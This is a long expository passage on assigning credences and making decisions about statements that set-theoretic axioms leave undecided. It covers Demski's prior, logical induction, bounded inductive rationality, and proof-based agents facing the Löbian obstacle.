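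This is far more than anyone knows, but the condition has an attractive consequence for learning. Suppose an agent wonders whether every raven in an endless numbered sequence is black. It gives probability 0.2 to all of them being black and 0.5 to the colours being like independent tosses of a fair coin. The remaining 0.3 goes to completions in which every raven with an ordinary number is black but one with a nonstandard number isn't. The probability that the first n ravens are black is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, so after seeing n black ravens the agent's credence that all are black is 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ), which approaches 0.4 but never exceeds it. If the 0.3 had gone to all the ravens being black, ten black ravens would have raised the credence from 0.5 to above 0.999.

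Hutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, as instances of a universal claim that might be true are confirmed, a prior can assign the claim ever higher probability if and only if the prior meets Gaifman's condition and gives every such claim a positive initial probability. They also show that such priors exist. Demski acknowledges that his own prior lacks this property. He says the failure fits the semantics of first-order logic but is undesirable in other cases.

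An agent can satisfy the condition for whole numbers and still have any credence in CH from 0 to 1. Forcing adds no whole numbers, so if ZFC has a model whose whole numbers are the standard ones, it has both a model of this kind where CH is true and one where CH is false.

### Why no program can approximate it

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. The problem extends beyond that prior. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a theorem by Sawin and Demski. It states that if a program's probabilities converge to 1 on every true universal checkable sentence and meet some plausible coherence requirements, they must converge to arbitrarily low values for some truths of the next level of complexity.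 Sentences at that level have the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y pass this test".

We can see why if we suppose that a program produces better and better estimates of a coherent probability assignment that is certain of every true universal checkable sentence. Gödel's coding lets us write an arithmetical sentence D that means "the program's estimates of the probability of D fall below 0.01 infinitely often".

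Suppose D is false. Then from some point on, say the thousandth estimate, every estimate for D is at least 0.01. A computer can check each estimate, so this is a true universal checkable sentence and its probability is 1. But it implies that D is false, so the probability of D is 0 and the estimates must eventually fall below 0.01, which is a contradiction.

D is therefore true, and the estimates fall below 0.01 infinitely often. Since they converge, the limit of the program's probabilities for this true sentence is at most 0.01. The same argument works with any positive number in place of 0.01.

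Gaifman's condition would instead give D probability 1, because every instance of D is provable. D states that after every estimate there is a later one below 0.01, and running the program for long enough confirms this for any particular estimate. No program can approximate a coherent assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition.

The designer of an agent has to give up either Gaifman's condition or a computable prior. Hutter and colleagues keep the condition and accept a prior that can't be computed. Demski gives up the condition, as do Garrabrant and colleagues with their logical inductors. Giving it up does real but limited harm. The agent with the insurance policy errs only about what happens at some unspecified time. Its credences about any fixed deadline are correct, so it loses nothing if all its payoffs arrive by a known date.

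### Evidence or design

In the toy case, the probability of 2/3 for CH isn't based on any evidence, though it looks as if it were. Defenders of such priors can reply that a prior is meant to let later evidence change an agent's credences, not to summarise evidence. The usual rule for updating on evidence can never raise a credence of 0, so Hahn asks that any sentence of length n that isn't already ruled out get a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. Hahn also accepts that many coherent priors are possible. The researchers at the workshop described in the note were looking for the best one, or at least for properties that a good one should have.

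Another reply is that the choice of notation matters less as evidence accumulates. Demski explains a standard comparison in which one prior dominates another if it gives everything at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. An agent using the dominant prior then needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusion. In the toy case, one notation gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of CH and another gives 2 to 1 against. If both agents learned something 1,000 times as likely if CH is true as if it is false, their odds would become 2,000 to 1 and 500 to 1 in favour, and both would stake their units on CH.

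This works well for ravens, since there is always another raven to look at. It is much less convincing for CH. Every theorem of ZFC already has probability 1, so a logically omniscient agent learns nothing from proofs. It could change its credence in CH only by accepting a sentence that ZFC doesn't prove, and the size of the change would depend on how the prior related that sentence to CH. Unless the agent has good reason to accept such sentences, its credence in CH stays at the value that its designer's notation produced.

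Demski's prior can also mishandle evidence that does arrive. Paul Christiano noticed the problem, and Hahn illustrates it with an enormous list of unrelated claims of which exactly 90% are true. In a version with ten claims, exactly one of them false, each should have probability 0.9 if nothing else distinguishes them. But the process tends to draw the shortest claim or its negation first. If the two are equally long, it is about equally likely to draw either, so the claim's probability is close to 0.5. The process therefore treats short sentences as likely exceptions to statistical trends. This is a serious defect if an agent hopes to judge CH and other independent statements by the record of similar statements, because the ones mathematicians care about tend to be short compared with the vast number of sentences nobody uses.

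A further difficulty is that real agents aren't logically omniscient and learn theorems one at a time. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post on updating credences in response to proofs, argues that someone who chooses which theorems an agent learns can push its credence in a sentence arbitrarily far. Suppose the agent gives S a credence of 0.5 and regards a series of other sentences as independent coin tosses. Learning that S implies the first of them rules out the cases where S is true and that sentence is false, which halves the odds on S. After five such theorems, each about a different coin toss, the odds are 1 to 32. All five theorems are true, but the agent's credence now depends on which theorems it was shown. The post's real-life example is that people may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into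 pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.

Researchers have repaired some of these faults. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that nobody can manipulate in this way and that still converges to a coherent assignment. It uses Demski's process but checks only for contradictions that can be detected with propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes another version, which draws random programs instead of random sentences. This replaces the choice of notation with a choice of programming language, and *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version lacks some good properties one might expect on empirical questions. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* instead chooses the probabilities that would score best if an adversary picked the model, though its author thinks Demski's prior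 is better.

These proposals improve how an agent learns, but none gives a reason to think that CH is more likely to be true than false. Hosni and Landes mention that an agent whose information doesn't fix a single probability could instead keep the whole set of probability assignments compatible with that information. An agent that knows only ZFC must then choose again between rules such as maximality and worst-case choice for its bets on CH, although to be coherent, it must still never bet on V = L at odds it would refuse for CH.

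## What logical induction says about independent statements

Demski's prior describes an agent that already knows every theorem of its axioms, whereas logical induction describes one that learns theorems gradually and needs sensible beliefs in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016, and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) calls it possibly the institute's most significant technical result to date. Its theorems tightly constrain beliefs about sentences that the axioms will eventually settle, such as a claim about a remote digit of pi, but constrain beliefs about independent sentences much less.

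### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market that has a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every share, and it has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents for the continuum hypothesis (CH) is a credence of 0.3.

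A list of theorems grows over time. On day n, it might contain every theorem of ZFC with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears on it, though possibly long after the reasoner has had to assign that theorem a probability.

The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares in sentences each day. Their orders can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order.

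The continuity rule deals with sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents it is true, and a trader would buy. At 50 cents or more it is false, and the trader would sell. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it would be doing one or the other at every price. If its orders change continuously, it does neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

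Judging a trader's performance requires valuing its shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues do this using "worlds", which assign true or false to every sentence. A world is still open on day n if it agrees with the theorems listed so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Some open worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet, and the growing list of theorems gradually eliminates these worlds. In each open world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash, plus 1 dollar for every share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus 1 dollar for every such share it owes.

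A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds open on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem is on the list, each share is worth 1 dollar in every open world, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever. Its losses never exceed what it spent before the theorem appeared. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

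Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any axioms that a computer can list. The program combines the traders into one pool, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain.

### Bets that never settle

Suppose a trader buys ten shares of CH at 30 cents each. The trader gains 7 dollars in worlds where CH is true and loses 3 dollars in worlds where it is false. ZFC neither proves nor refutes CH, so worlds of both kinds remain possible every day, and the trader's position never changes. If CH were a theorem, its proof would eventually rule out the worlds in which the trader loses.

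Traders can still profit from CH even if no one settles it. If the reasoner prices CH at 30 cents and its negation at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so the pair is worth 1 dollar and the trader gains 20 cents. The trader exploits the market by repeating the purchase. A bookmaker who lets an agent stake 40 units for a return of 100 on S, and offers the same bet on its negation, is in effect selling both shares at 40 cents. The bookmaker would lose without limit if it kept offering both bets and always paid the winning one.

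But no trader can exploit a price for CH that stays at 30 cents, if the other prices are consistent with it. A trader that buys a share every day gains 70 cents a day in worlds where CH is true, but it loses 30 cents a day in the others, with no limit on its total losses. A trader that sells a share every day also risks unlimited losses, because it loses 70 cents a day in worlds where CH is true. The same reasoning applies to a price of 60 cents.

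### Where the limiting belief can lie

But the price of CH can't keep swinging between two fixed levels forever. If it fell to 30 cents and rose to 50 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and gain 20 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues use this strategy to prove that a logical inductor's price for every sentence converges. The limit is the inductor's limiting belief in that sentence.

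"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs are coherent. For an inductor over ZFC, these beliefs therefore define a probability measure over the completions of ZFC.

Another theorem shows that the limiting belief in an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. A trader could buy one share of CH when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, without ever spending more than 1 dollar in total. If the price approached 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares, each worth 1 dollar in the open worlds where CH is true. It would then exploit the market, so the price can't approach 0. A similar trader that sells shares prevents the price from approaching 1. The argument doesn't require CH to be true, because the trader's gains count in any world that the theorems haven't ruled out.

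How close to 0 or 1 the limit can be depends on how complex the sentence is. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. (Strictly, it is the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print it.) There is a positive constant C, the same for every sentence, such that the limiting belief in an independent sentence is

at least C × 2^(−κ) and at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ).

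If a program of 100 bits could print CH and C were 1, the limiting belief in CH would have to lie between about 10⁻³⁰ and 1 − 10⁻³⁰. These bounds are far too wide to help the agent that can keep 40 units or stake them, which needs to know whether its credence is above or below 0.4. The bounds depend less on notation than the probabilities in Demski's prior do, because choosing another programming language changes only the constant.

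Logical inductors are much better at judging sentences that the axioms decide. If an efficient program produces a list of theorems, the probability that the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the later theorems take far longer than n days to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. If distant digits of pi are too hard to predict, the inductor learns to give probability 0.1 to the claim that such a digit is a 7, until it has time to calculate it.

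Garrabrant and colleagues state their calibration theorems only for decidable sentences. Roughly, among the decidable sentences that an inductor prices near 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be theorems, provided that this share converges. Independent sentences can't be proved or refuted, so there is no record against which to calibrate an inductor's price for CH.

All these results are about the long run. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones still leaves a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict the price of CH on the day an agent has to bet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

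### Holding a belief in place

Non-dogmatism and the complexity bounds exclude only the extremes, and the criterion does not narrow the limiting belief any further. For any independent sentence S and any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, there is a logical inductor whose belief in S converges to exactly that fraction. MIRI (2016) listed this result among its research updates that November.

The proof adds another trader, called Vice, to the pool for which the program sets its prices. Vice pushes the price of S toward a target by buying S when the price is below the target and selling when it is above. In a simple version, the number of shares it trades each day equals the gap between the target and the price.

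Suppose the target is 0.3 and the price one day is 0.5. Vice sells 0.2 shares for 10 cents. If S is false, it keeps the 10 cents. If S is true, it owes 20 cents and is 10 cents down. Weighting these results by the target gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents, or 0.04 dollars, which is the square of the gap. This works on any day and for any target a. If p is the price, Vice buys a − p shares and the weighted average of its gains is

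a(a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a)(a − p)p = (a − p)².

The weighted average of Vice's total gains therefore never falls, and it grows whenever the price misses the target.

Suppose the program sets prices so that Vice and the ordinary traders together never gain more than 1 dollar in any open world, and it limits the ordinary traders' budgets so that together they never lose more than 2 dollars. Vice can then never gain more than 3 dollars. Because S is independent, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both stay open, and this limit applies to both. The weighted average of Vice's gains therefore can't exceed 3, so the squares of the gaps add up to at most 3. The price can miss the target by 0.1 or more on at most 300 days, and it must converge to 0.3.

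Ordinary traders also cannot get rich at Vice's expense. Vice gains at most 3 dollars if S is false, and the weighted average of its gains never falls below 0, so it loses at most 7 dollars if S is true, because 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. By the same reasoning, Vice loses less than 2 dollars if S is false. The ordinary traders together can therefore never gain more than 8 dollars. None of them exploits the market, so the prices still form a logical inductor.

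Vice can't do this to a theorem. A proof would eventually rule out the worlds where the theorem is false, and ordinary traders could then keep paying Vice about 30 cents for shares certain to be worth 1 dollar.

Vice seems to have been the first logical inductor with a known limiting belief in a particular independent sentence. A designer can also use it to set several limiting beliefs at once, such as 0.2 for the claim that the continuum has size ℵ₁, 0.5 for ℵ₂ and 0.3 for anything larger. The method works for any finite list of independent alternatives of which exactly one must be true, as long as the targets are positive fractions that add up to 1.

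The freedom doesn't extend to infinitely many sentences at once. For example, no logical inductor over PA gives positive probability to the completion that contains all the truths about whole numbers. If one did, some finite list of those truths would rule out enough other completions to leave this one with more than half of the remaining probability. Every other truth about whole numbers would then have a probability above 1/2, given that list. A program can approximate an inductor's limiting probabilities by revising its estimates indefinitely, so it could approximate the truths about whole numbers the same way. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

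### Opposite choices from the same axioms

Suppose two agents use logical inductors over ZFC, one with a limiting belief of 0.3 in CH and the other with 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues don't recommend using such beliefs to bet on CH, but under expected utility theory the first agent should keep its 40 units and the second should stake its own 40. Both will eventually learn every theorem of ZFC, and no efficient trader can exploit either of them.

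This looks like a defect to anyone who hoped the criterion would provide a credence. The designer chose 0.3 or 0.6 and built a trader to enforce it, so the number, like Demski's 2/3, isn't based on evidence. If the universe view is right, one of the agents is further from the truth than the other and will never find out.

A defender of logical induction can reply that a criterion for reasoning from ZFC should leave open what ZFC leaves open. A rule that gave every agent a credence of 0.45 in CH would need information beyond the axioms. If CH has no truth value, there is nothing for that information to be about. In the long run, the agents must still agree on all theorems and have coherent beliefs. Many defenders of ordinary probability theory accept the same kind of freedom, since the theory lets two coherent people start with different credences about tomorrow's weather.

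People who disagree about the weather can expect new evidence to bring them closer together, but it is less clear that this would happen with CH. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom gives a logical inductor over the enlarged set of axioms. *What are universal inductors again* explains that a single inductor over strings of bits can serve for PA, ZFC or any other such theory if one matches bits to sentences and conditions on the bits that stand for proven theorems. If two agents who disagree about CH both accept an axiom that settles it, their beliefs in CH will converge to the same value, 0 or 1.

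If an axiom doesn't settle CH, the designer can also choose whether it counts as evidence for or against CH. Take the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, and assume that it is consistent with ZFC. All four combinations of truth values for the axiom and CH are then consistent with ZFC, and Vice can hold a target for each. Suppose two agents both have a credence of 0.3 in CH and 0.4 in the axiom, but one agent's designer gives 0.24 to both being true and the other's gives 0.06. If the agents come to accept the axiom, the first agent's credence in CH rises to 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 and it stakes its units, while the second agent's credence falls to 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 and it keeps them.

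*Universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two inductors over bits must dominate each other, as one prior can dominate another. If they must, there would be a limit on how much extra evidence one agent could need to catch up with the other, and so on how long such disagreements can last. But an agent would still need a reason to accept sentences that ZFC doesn't prove.

Averaging the two inductors' prices may not settle the disagreement, because the average may not be a logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample, in answer to a question from Sam Eisenstat. It uses a second inductor with enough computing time to work out the first one's prices. For each day there is a sentence that means "the first inductor prices this sentence below 50 cents today". The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, while the second's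 are near 1 dollar or 0, so the averages are near 75 or 25 cents. When the average is near 75 cents, the sentence is true, and an efficient trader can buy shares that are certain to be worth 1 dollar. A designer who wants a credence of 0.45 in CH would do better to give Vice that target.

The defence of this freedom is weakest for universal checkable sentences. If ZFC is 1-consistent, Con(ZFC) is independent of it, so Vice can also hold an inductor's belief in Con(ZFC) at 0.3. Like an agent with Demski's prior, an agent with this belief would pay for insurance against a contradiction that never comes. Most people regard this belief as mistaken, even though it is coherent. The criterion treats Con(ZFC) and CH alike because it depends on what the axioms can prove, which is not enough to separate an unprovable fact from a question that has no answer. The freedom is therefore appropriate for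 CH only if CH is indeterminate, or if nothing beyond ZFC bears on its truth.

### From prices to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about which sentences to think about. An agent that needs the price of CH can't make it focus on CH. The obvious way to make decisions with the algorithm is to use its prices as credences and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

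Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that this fails in general because some claims are about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose an agent never stakes because its prices imply that staking would return nothing. Nobody observes what staking would have returned, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. Bets on these claims never settle, just like bets on independent sentences, even when the claim is about something as ordinary as whether a bookmaker pays. An agent could avoid the problem by sometimes acting at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

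"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" evaluates an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options and a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for following it.

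A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives in the long run. Second, it may reject a hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than its own estimates only if it does what the hypothesis recommends from time to time, and the rewards on those occasions fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

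Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision by promising a reward, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances don't inflate the agent's estimates in the long run.

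As a result, if an option always guarantees a certain reward and the agent can efficiently identify that option, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It also learns to value an unpredictable option at its average reward. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a known sum and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of pi is 1. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to take the bet when the sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above.

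### Learning from what the bookmaker pays

Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss independent statements, but one can apply their theorems to a long series of bets on them. If we divide the units by 100, keeping 40 units gives a reward of 0.4 and a winning stake gives 1. If the bookmaker never pays out on independent statements, staking always earns 0. A hypothesis that recommends keeping the units and promises a reward of 0.4 is always accurate, so the agent must earn at least 0.4 on average, which requires keeping its units in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

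If the bookmaker pays out on statements that follow from V = L, the agent learns to stake on those it can efficiently recognise. If the payments look random to the agent and 30% of stakes on S win, it learns to refuse the offer on S. If the bookmaker also pays on exactly one of S and not-S each time, the twin offer on not-S wins 70% of the time, and the agent learns to accept it. The agent then averages 110 units from each pair of offers, 40 from refusing the first and 70 from accepting the twin, compared with 80 for an agent that refuses both.

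The agent doesn't need a credence in S in any of these cases. Two agents that started with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 would learn to earn at least as much as any efficient strategy whose payoff they could rely on. Their disagreement about CH would stop mattering, because they can get feedback from the bookmaker's behaviour that they can't get from ZFC. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, suggests a similar role for logical induction itself. While the search for a proof continues, an agent could use an inductor's prices to judge whether another agent will cooperate. This is promising when the other agent eventually acts and so settles the question.

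The theory gives much less guidance for an AI system whose designers want it to endorse true conjectures but can't score its answers on the independent ones. The system observes no reward for those answers, so it has nothing to learn from. The theory is no more helpful for a single bet on CH, because both conditions concern only the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could, in practice, give people the right odds for betting on a conjecture such as Goldbach's, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

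No one has shown how to combine this way of learning from rewards with coherent beliefs about mathematics, either. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors that sometimes choose pseudorandomly. They leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also guarantee the kind of coherence logical inductors have.

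## Agents that act on proofs and the consistency of their own axioms

An agent can also decide without credences, by taking an action only when it has a proof that the action is good enough. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, from the agent's axioms T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback in expected utility, even if the component is clever and untrustworthy.

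### The default decides

Fallenstein and Soares don't apply this design to bets on independent statements, but an example shows what it would do. Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC and has to decide whether to stake its 40 units on CH, and its fallback is to keep them. To stake them, it needs a proof that staking is at least as good as keeping. This holds only if CH is true, so the proof would also prove CH. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent keeps its units however large the prize is.

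If the fallback is to stake, the agent needs a proof that keeping is at least as good before it will keep, and such a proof would refute CH. That proof doesn't exist either, so the agent stakes. Two agents with the same axioms and goal make opposite choices because their programmers chose different defaults.

The agent in the post *A simple model of the Loebstacle* depends less on the default. It goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove will yield at least that much. In the bet on CH, it can't prove that staking yields 100, or even 40, but it can prove that keeping yields 40, so it keeps.

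This is a version of worst-case choice. Axioms like those of ZFC prove exactly what holds in all their models, so the payoff an agent can prove for an action is its lowest payoff in any model. Like other agents that choose by worst case, the agent stakes twice if it receives the offer on CH and its twin together.

### Why searching longer doesn't help

An agent that searches for a proof of an independent statement never finishes, and in general it can't recognise that it should stop.

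No program can always tell whether a sentence is independent of T, if T is a consistent system such as PA or ZFC. With such a program, we could find out whether T proves any given sentence. If the sentence is independent, T doesn't prove it. If it isn't, a search through all proofs will eventually reach either a proof or a refutation. But logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can determine whether these systems prove any given sentence. For the same reason, no program can calculate from a sentence how long a search has to fail before the agent can conclude that no proof exists.

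The agent can't prove that a particular statement is independent of its own axioms either. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in T that T doesn't prove S would also show that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless T is inconsistent.

The agent can prove that CH is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. So if it found a proof of CH from ZFC, it could deduce that its axioms were contradictory. But the agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe only checks whether a proof is valid, so it would accept this one and stake its units. Searching longer for a proof of CH is useless if ZFC is consistent, and could lead the agent to act on a worthless proof if it isn't.

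### Trusting a successor

Suppose the offer on S comes first and the twin comes later. Accepting the first guarantees 100 only if the agent will also accept the second, so it has to prove that it will. One method is backward induction, which works out the last choice first. If the later search for proofs is short, the agent can run that search in advance.

An agent can't predict a smarter successor's choices in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. A 2015 MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems, treats the ability to act without first planning every later action as a requirement for any agent with limited computing power.

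Suppose the successor will also act only on proofs from T. The agent would like to reason that the successor will do something only if T proves that it is good enough, that whatever T proves is true, and that what the successor does will therefore be good enough. To carry out the middle step in T, the agent needs T to prove, for each relevant sentence φ,

if T proves φ, then φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). A consistent T can't prove Con(T). Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. The same problem therefore affects every sentence that T doesn't prove.

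We can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add the negation of φ to T. The enlarged system proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding the negation of φ to T can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the negation of φ contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

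The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof of φ only if φ is already provable in T. This defeats the purpose of delegating to a successor that can find proofs the agent can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which creates a repeating pattern.

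### A game in which every agent quits

*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to a game. Agents act in turn, and each can quit, explode or continue. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. If the nth agent continues, it earns 1/2ⁿ and the next agent chooses. If every agent continued, they would earn a total of 1.

Suppose each agent uses the ordered search for proofs, and exploding comes first on its list whenever several actions tie. If T is inconsistent, T proves that exploding yields the highest utility on the list, so the next agent explodes. The first agent can't rule this out because it can't prove Con(T). The best lower bound it can prove for continuing is 1/2 − 10 = −9.5. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits, and any later agent would do the same.

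In this game the decision hinges on an independent statement that most people who use T believe. Suppose the first agent instead maximises expected utility, with credence c in Con(T), and expects the next agent to quit if T is consistent and explode if it isn't. Continuing is then worth

0.5c − 9.5(1 − c) = 10c − 9.5,

which is positive when c is above 0.95. The agent that relies on proofs quits however strong the grounds for trusting T are, because it gives full weight to models in which some nonstandard integer codes a contradiction.

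Fallenstein and Soares found the same difficulty in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that doing so is better. Such a machine can't approve a successor that checks proofs in the same system. It also has trouble proving that any change is strictly better than carrying on as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, its future self could accept a proof for any policy, and the one it adopted might happen to be the best. The machine can't prove that this won't happen.

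### The danger of too much trust

Gödel's second theorem implies that we can't give the agent the trust it lacks by adding an axiom that whatever its own system proves, including with this axiom, is true. The resulting system would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also argue informally that too much trust would be dangerous even for agents that don't use formal proofs.

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. If it does nothing now, it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

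An agent that reasons in ZFC and presses the button by default avoids the paradox, because it can't prove that waiting is good enough. The Löbian obstacle therefore has some value, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

Löb's theorem can also help agents that act on proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. If T proved that both cooperate, both would find a proof and cooperate. This conditional follows from their code and can be proved in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate, and they do. The argument relies on a proof of cooperation causing the players to cooperate.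 A proof that a successor's action is good doesn't make the action good, so the corresponding conditional for successors can't be proved in T in a similar way.

### Climbing to stronger axioms

The simplest remedy is to let each agent reason in a stronger system than its successor. Adding Con(T) to T gives a stronger system, but it justifies trust only in T's proofs of sentences saying that every number passes some computable check. To cover every kind of goal, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with T₀ = ZFC and form Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ, for every formula φ(x), an axiom stating that φ(x) holds whenever Tₙ proves it. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₆.

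That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on down to T₀, so the agent can rewrite itself only seven times this way. Starting from a higher theory allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less. An agent that reasons in T₁ can prove Con(ZFC) and would stake 40 units on it, but its successor can't prove it and would keep the units.

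The designer also needs a justification for using these systems. Fallenstein and Soares note that the systems are all consistent if we assume ZFC and an inaccessible cardinal. The designer has to accept that assumption without a proof from the systems themselves.

In 2013, Fallenstein found a more promising sequence, which reverses the direction of trust. Each system Tₙ proves that if the next system, Tₙ₊₁, proves a universal checkable sentence, that sentence is true. The trust covers only sentences of this kind, but no system has to prove that its own theorems are true, and an agent can go on approving successors forever.

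Many safety goals have this form. "The AI never destroys the world" means that for every time t, the AI hasn't destroyed the world by t, and if the environment is computable, a computer can check each instance. Fallenstein and Soares show how to fit some goals about total reward into the same form when later rewards count for less and less, so that their total weight is finite. To prove that an action does at least as well as the fallback, it is enough to show that, for any two cut-off times, the action's rewards up to the first, plus the most it could earn afterwards, are at least the fallback's rewards up to the second. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions and the total weight is computable, each comparison is a finite calculation.

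The goal of pressing a button at some time can't be stated as a universal checkable sentence, because it says that a suitable time exists and gives no deadline. An agent using Fallenstein's sequence therefore doesn't trust the kind of claim that causes the procrastination paradox. The sequence also doesn't help with a goal that depends on CH, since CH isn't a universal checkable sentence either.

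### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different approach in 2013. They wanted an agent to assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. A successor could then use the same system as the agent instead of a weaker one.

*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains why such self-knowledge can't be exact. Consider a sentence G that means "my probability for G is below 1". If the agent gives G probability 1 and knows this exactly, it is certain that G is false, so its probability should be 0. If it gives G a lower probability and knows this, it is certain that G is true, so its probability should be 1. A coherent agent therefore can't know exactly what probability it gives G.

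Christiano and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement. Let P(φ) be the probability the agent gives φ. Their reflection principle is that for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but may not know the exact value. Let G be the statement "my probability for G is below 0.3". If the probability were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain that G was false and give it probability 0, a contradiction. If the probability were below 0.3, the agent would likewise be certain that G was true and give it probability 1, again a contradiction. So the probability is exactly 0.3. The agent is sure that the value is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives probability 0.3 to the value being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or slightly above.

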